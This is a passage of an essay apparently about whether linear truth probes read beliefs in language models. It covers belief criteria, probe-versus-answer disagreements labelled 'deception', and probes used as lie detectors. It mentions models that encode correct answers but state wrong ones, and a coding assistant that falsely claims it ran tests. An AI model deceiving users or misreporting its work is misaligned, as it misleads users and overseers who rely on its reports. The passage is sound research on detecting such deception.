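For probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters often changed the score about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The probes were sensitive to context, but not always in a way that would make sense for beliefs.

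### Four conditions for a belief

Dissociations between probe scores bear on three of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for calling a representation a belief.

| Condition | What it requires | What dissociations between probe scores can add |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded values are mostly right where the model should know the answer | Whether accuracy survives when a correlate points the other way |
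| Coherence | Negations get opposite values, paraphrases get the same value, and combined statements also work | Direct evidence, if the test items are negations or paraphrases |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works on every subject | Direct evidence, if a probe works on one subject and fails on another |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to decide what to write | Nothing, because this takes an intervention |

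A belief probe doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, because it should be wrong whenever the model is. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since a model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why a model succeeds.

If a model stored truth along one direction but reversed it for some subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods of decoding. A probe with an AUROC of 0 on one subject and 1 on another therefore fails their uniformity condition, even though it separates true from false perfectly on both. They describe uniformity as a practical requirement. A model could track truth differently for each subject, but researchers then couldn't read its beliefs on a new subject without first finding out how it tracks truth there.

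Even a representation that met the first three conditions might not be a belief. For example, a representation of whether a claim is widely accepted could be accurate on settled facts, coherent under negation and uniform across subjects.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Sometimes a probe classifies a statement correctly while the model itself gives the wrong answer. This is a dissociation between two measures of the same model, and some researchers have compared it to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and described three classes:

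- In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", both are confident, but only the probe is right.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

They kept the quotation marks around "deception" because human deception involves a view of what other people think, which they didn't believe these models had. The table shows accuracy for GPT-J.

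| Questions | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exams | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On the first two sets, the probe and the model were rarely both confident and in disagreement, and the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only the factual claims produced many cases of "deception", and the probe also made many errors on them. On the science questions, the average of the two did clearly better than either alone, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

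A large gap in accuracy between a probe and a model's answers needn't mean that the model encodes a judgement its answers don't reflect. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for every true claim and 0.7 for every false one. It will always answer "true", and if half the claims are true, it will be right half the time. A probe that reads the same probability but learns a threshold of 0.8 will make no mistakes. Probes are also trained on labelled examples, which gives them an advantage. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL similar training, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on the science questions and the factual claims, but not on the web questions.

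More recent work has found gaps that a badly placed threshold can't explain. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares how well internal and external scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones for the same question. The internal scores did better in all three models tested, by a relative average of 40%. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that one probe can decode the correct option from a model's activations while another decodes the option the model will choose, often with over 90% accuracy, and that the two options often differ.

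These studies make it harder to dismiss disagreements as poor calibration, but they don't show that the models lied. A speaker lies by saying something they believe is false, usually in order to mislead. A probe can at best provide evidence about whether the model believes the statement is false. A model might also have the right answer in its activations but fail to use it.

### What defenders of truth probes can say

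The objection that a probe tracks some unknown correlate of truth explains nothing until someone names the correlate, which must account for a wide range of successes. Truth probes trained on number comparisons worked on Spanish translations, where Garg found that wording alone didn't help. Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe worked on personas and topics that were absent from its training data. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on different factual tasks point in different directions in early layers but become more alike in later ones, as expected if they are converging on one feature. The single hypothesis that the probes track truth explains all these results.

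There is also reason to expect models to track truth, because doing so makes it easier to predict text about the world. Levinstein and Herrmann, although they criticise probes, make this argument against sceptics who say that a system trained only to predict the next word has no use for truth. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit but still needs accurate beliefs about companies.

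Someone persuaded by these points could reasonably give the unknown correlate a prior of 0.10, which gives truth a probability of 0.77 in the example above. But broad transfer is much stronger evidence against narrow rivals, such as writing style, than against "widely believed" or "what the assistant would normally say", because these accompany truth in nearly every dataset people can label.

For some purposes, a lie detector doesn't need to encode truth, because it only has to classify the statements it is used on. A probe that tracks common belief is enough to detect when a company's chatbot tells users that the Moon landing was staged. The same probe would be useless for checking whether a coding assistant ran the tests it says it ran, because there is no common belief about that. Researchers could find this out by testing the probe on true and false reports of that kind, without first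 settling whether it encodes truth. They would need to test it again after any further training of the model. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, new documents changed which claims a fixed probe classified as true, so a probe that detects lies could still label a falsehood true if the model has learned to believe it.
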